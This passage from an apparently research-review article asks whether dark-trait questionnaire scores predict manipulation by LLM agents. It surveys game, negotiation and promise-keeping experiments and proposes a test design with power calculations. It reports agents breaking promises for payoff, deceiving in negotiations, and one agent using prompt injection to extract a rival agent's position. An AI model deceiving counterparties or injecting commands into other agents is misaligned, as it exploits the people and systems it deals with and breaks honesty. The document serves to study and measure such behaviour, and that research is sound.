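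$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \gamma\, C(s,a \mid p)$$

$C$ comes from a classifier that rates the action as high (1), low (−1) or neutral (0) on trait $p$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the trait counts. To train the classifier, the researchers had GPT-4 expand items from the SD3 and a Big Five questionnaire into 120,000 sentences. The definition of Machiavellianism therefore came from the SD3, but no agent answered the questionnaire.

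The Machiavellian profile changed the agents' behavior at first, but the change faded. On an index where 0 means no more Machiavellian than an agent without a profile, the high-Machiavellianism agents started at .44 and ended at .02. Their average score over 15 games was 5.9, compared with 5.6 for agents without a profile and 5.5 for those with a low-Machiavellianism profile. The difference between the high profile and no profile could easily be due to chance (p = .388). The difference between the high and low profiles was statistically significant (p = .014), but it was one of 24 such comparisons across eight traits. Openness had a much larger effect on scores, which averaged 6.5 with the high profile and 4.4 with the low one.

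The equation suggests that the trait faded because its push toward manipulation stayed fixed while the agent learned what the game rewards. Suppose the agent chooses between a manipulative action and an honest one, with $\gamma$ = 1 and probabilities proportional to $e^{Q'}$. Before it has learned anything, both actions have the same $Q$, and the adjustment favors manipulation by 2 points. The agent then manipulates with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88 percent. If it later learns that honesty is worth 3 points more than manipulation, the probability falls to 27 percent under the same trait setting.

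These games also rarely rewarded manipulation. GPT-4 classed only 4.2 percent of the moves in the games' official solutions as highly Machiavellian, compared with 18.6 percent as highly open. The results might differ in a game that a player could win by deceiving someone.

### Fifteen rounds with the same partner

A schemer has a reputation to protect in a repeated game, unlike in the one-shot ultimatum game. In Split or Steal, two players talk and then each secretly chooses to split or steal. Each gets 3 points if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) ran 160 sessions of 15 rounds in Portuguese. Four small models played 20 characters, including a profit-minded car salesman, a cynic and a woman who forgives easily. Their partner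 was always GPT-4.1 mini, with no assigned personality.

Both players split in about 74 percent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 percent. Self-interested characters and two "analytical" ones, a detached thinker and a gambler, exploited their partner more than kind or dutiful characters did. Two of the four models split in every round of most sessions, whatever character they were playing, so any effect of the characters came mainly from the other two models.

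The selfish characters could have been acting selfishly even though they usually split. A theft gains 2 points once, but each later round in which both players steal leaves the thief 2 points worse off than if both had split, so two rounds of retaliation turn the theft into a loss. A calculating player who knows when the game ends would therefore split 14 times and steal in the last round, exploiting the partner in only 7 percent of rounds. Leon and colleagues compared the groups of characters on all rounds together, but the final round alone might have distinguished the calculating characters from the friendly ones.

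### Warmth and dominance in 180,000 negotiations

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of negotiating agents, in which people wrote prompts for agents that competed in a tournament. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over things such as a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated the prompts, rather than the models, from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness).

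Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that agents with warmer prompts earned more overall, created more value for both sides and left a better impression, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Warm agents did better because they reached more deals. When negotiations ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more. Dominant agents also deadlocked more often.

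Suppose Iris's warm agent closes 80 of 100 attempted sales at an average profit of $10, while Jack's dominant agent closes 60 of 100 at $12. Someone who compared only the average profit on completed sales would choose Jack's agent, although it earns $720 in total and Iris's earns $800.

The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so these are associations. People who wrote warm prompts may also have given better bargaining advice. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating anyway.

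Low warmth is also a poor stand-in for Machiavellianism, since a manipulator can be charming. An earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations describes two agents that come closer to the theory. The one that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its position, and ranked among the worst 4 percent for the impression it left. The best all-round agent planned in detail before each negotiation and took steps to keep its plan secret. It reached deals in 81 percent of its negotiations, ranked in the top 7 percent for claiming value, and left one of the best impressions. According to the theory, a successful Machiavellian plans carefully, keeps secrets and maintains good relations, although nothing suggests that this agent lied or cheated.

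Tactical instructions can have large effects even when they don't assign a personality. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make alliances and often break them. At first, 59 percent of Mistral-Small's orders left units in place. That fell to 24 percent after the researchers rewrote its instructions three times, urging more aggression each time. A similar model won 9 games out of 10 with the most aggressive version, up from 3. The new instructions also included better examples of useful orders, so the push for aggression may not explain all of these changes.

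### Misconduct without a persona

Models differ in how they treat others even when no prompt gives them a character. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would keep a promise. The prompt stated what the model and the other players had announced, then asked for the model's actual choice. On average across six games, the models broke 56.6 percent of their promises, with rates ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

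The games had a single round, the researchers made the promises on the models' behalf, and the prompt told each model to maximize its payout. The results therefore show how models treat promises made for them, under an instruction that often favors breaking those promises. In one game, each player could put up to 5 tokens into a shared pot, and keeping them all always gave the highest payout. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83 percent of their promises in this game. A player who always keeps everything would break five sixths of them, the same rate, because only one of the six possible promises is to give nothing. These models may have been ignoring the promise and choosing the highest payout.

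The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Another model rated 20,428 cases of promise-breaking, and by its ratings most models usually showed little or no awareness that they were breaking their word. Such models could break promises often without being inclined to deceive, though they may also have had reasons they didn't write down.

A low rate of promise-breaking can also be misleading. Qwen3-30B kept every promise about the shared pot, but in a game about joint effort, it passed up nearly every chance to gain by breaking a promise without hurting anyone else. It may keep promises partly because it is bad at spotting a better option, so a trait score that predicted its low rate might be predicting weak arithmetic.

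Models from the same developer can also behave quite differently. Qwen3-235B broke 56.6 percent of its promises, nearly twice the rate of the smaller Qwen3-30B. The three versions of GPT-5 differed less, breaking between 55.5 and 66.7 percent.

### The closest thing to a direct test

Each earlier experiment has only part of what a direct test needs. The PsySafe experiments recorded dark-trait scores and dangerous behavior, but pooled agents whose prompts differed in how dark they were. Kocielnik and colleagues separated the questionnaire from the task, but measured broad traits and did not give the models anyone to exploit.

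In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025), models took on 50 personas and answered a questionnaire before a war game similar to Risk. Each answer added or subtracted points from certain playing rules. For example, a preference for quiet regions added points to attacking weak players. Software, rather than the models, then chose the moves, favoring those with the most points.

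When the playing rules were based on questionnaire answers, the personas played noticeably differently, and those with traits linked to strategic thinking performed better. The rules varied little when the models set them directly from the persona, without the questionnaire. But the experiment can't show that questionnaire answers predict behavior, because the researchers used the answers to create the behavior. A fair test would allow the model's behavior to differ from its answers.

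### How to run the missing test

A company that wanted to know whether a Machiavellianism score can screen its purchasing agents could proceed like this:

1. Write a large set of ruthless personas that differ in background, motives and wording.
2. Give each persona the questionnaire in its own conversation, with as many reversed items as ordinary ones.
3. Start new conversations in which the same persona negotiates for many rounds and can profit by deceiving a supplier.
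4. Have people who haven't seen the results rate how ruthless each prompt sounds.
5. Test whether the questionnaire score predicts deception better than those ratings alone.

The new conversations are needed because a model can match its behavior to answers that are still in its context. The suppliers should also follow fixed scripts, as Leon and colleagues recommend for their own game, where the partner's improvised choices may have encouraged cooperation. One supplier could trust the agent throughout, and another could punish every deception it discovers. If the score measures Machiavellianism as theory describes it, high scorers should deceive the trusting supplier more and hold back with the punishing one until the last round.

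The company would also need to distinguish deception from error. It could include deals in which a false statement gains the agent nothing. If the agent misstates the facts just as often in those deals, it is making mistakes rather than exploiting the other party.

Several models are necessary because an effect in one may be absent in another. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, rewrote one strategic persona as a paragraph, a list and a table without changing its meaning. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by as much as 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. If half of the company's personas were lists and half were paragraphs, a correlation between score and conduct might reflect only the format. Each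 persona should therefore appear in more than one format.

The fifth step is what distinguishes a useful score from an expensive way of reading the prompt. Vaccaro and colleagues have already shown that a simple rating of the prompt is associated with how an agent performs. Let $S$ be the questionnaire score, $B$ the rate of deception and $P$ the rated ruthlessness of the prompt. The correlation between score and behavior with the rating held constant is

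$$r_{SB \cdot P} = \frac{r_{SB} - r_{SP}\, r_{PB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SP}^2)(1 - r_{PB}^2)}}$$

If the questionnaire score correlates at .40 with deception, that would be impressive in research on people. But if the prompt rating correlates at .80 with the score and .50 with deception, the numerator of the partial correlation is .40 − .80 × .50 = 0, and the questionnaire adds nothing to what a reader could predict from the prompt. If the score instead correlated at .55 with deception, the partial correlation would be about .29, and the questionnaire would be worth using.

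### How many personas, runs and models

The number of independent cases needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation $r$, at the usual 5 percent threshold, is approximately

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

For $r$ = .20, this gives the 194 cases mentioned earlier. Halving the correlation to .10 roughly quadruples the number, to 782. Holding the prompt rating constant requires only one more case to detect a correlation of a given size, but the partial correlation may be much smaller than the original one.

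Repeated runs of one model with one persona don't count toward these totals, because every run shares the same weights and prompt. In the promise-breaking study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93 percent of situations, so the extra runs usually added no information. The MIT tournament had more than 180,000 negotiations but only 451 agents, and the number of agents limits what it can show about the effects of a prompt's warmth.

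Extra runs do help in one respect, because they measure each persona's rate of deception more precisely. Random variation in that rate weakens the correlation that a study observes. If $v_b$ is the variance of the true rates between personas, $v_w$ the average variance between runs of one persona and $m$ the number of runs, the observed correlation will be about

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r\sqrt{\frac{v_b}{v_b + v_w/m}}$$

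Suppose the personas deceive in 30 percent of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then $v_b$ = .0225 and $v_w$ = .30 × .70 − .0225 = .1875. For a true correlation of .20:

| Runs of each persona | Observed correlation | Personas needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .07 | about 1,830 | about 1,830 |
| 10 | .15 | about 360 | about 3,600 |
| 50 | .19 | about 230 | about 11,500 |
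| No limit | .20 | 194 | no limit |

Therefore, 194 is the minimum if behavior is measured perfectly. If long negotiations are expensive to run and personas are easy to write, the company should use many personas and run each only a few times. The personas must differ in substance, because two hundred light rewordings of one shrewd buyer would be little better than repeated runs of the same persona.

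Comparing scores across models is much harder because there are too few models. The promise-breaking study used nine, and with that sample size the true correlation would have to be about .82 for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The nine models were also not all independent, since three were versions of GPT-5 and two were versions of Qwen3. A more realistic study would test the same few hundred personas on several models, calculate the correlation separately for each model, and check whether it appears consistently.
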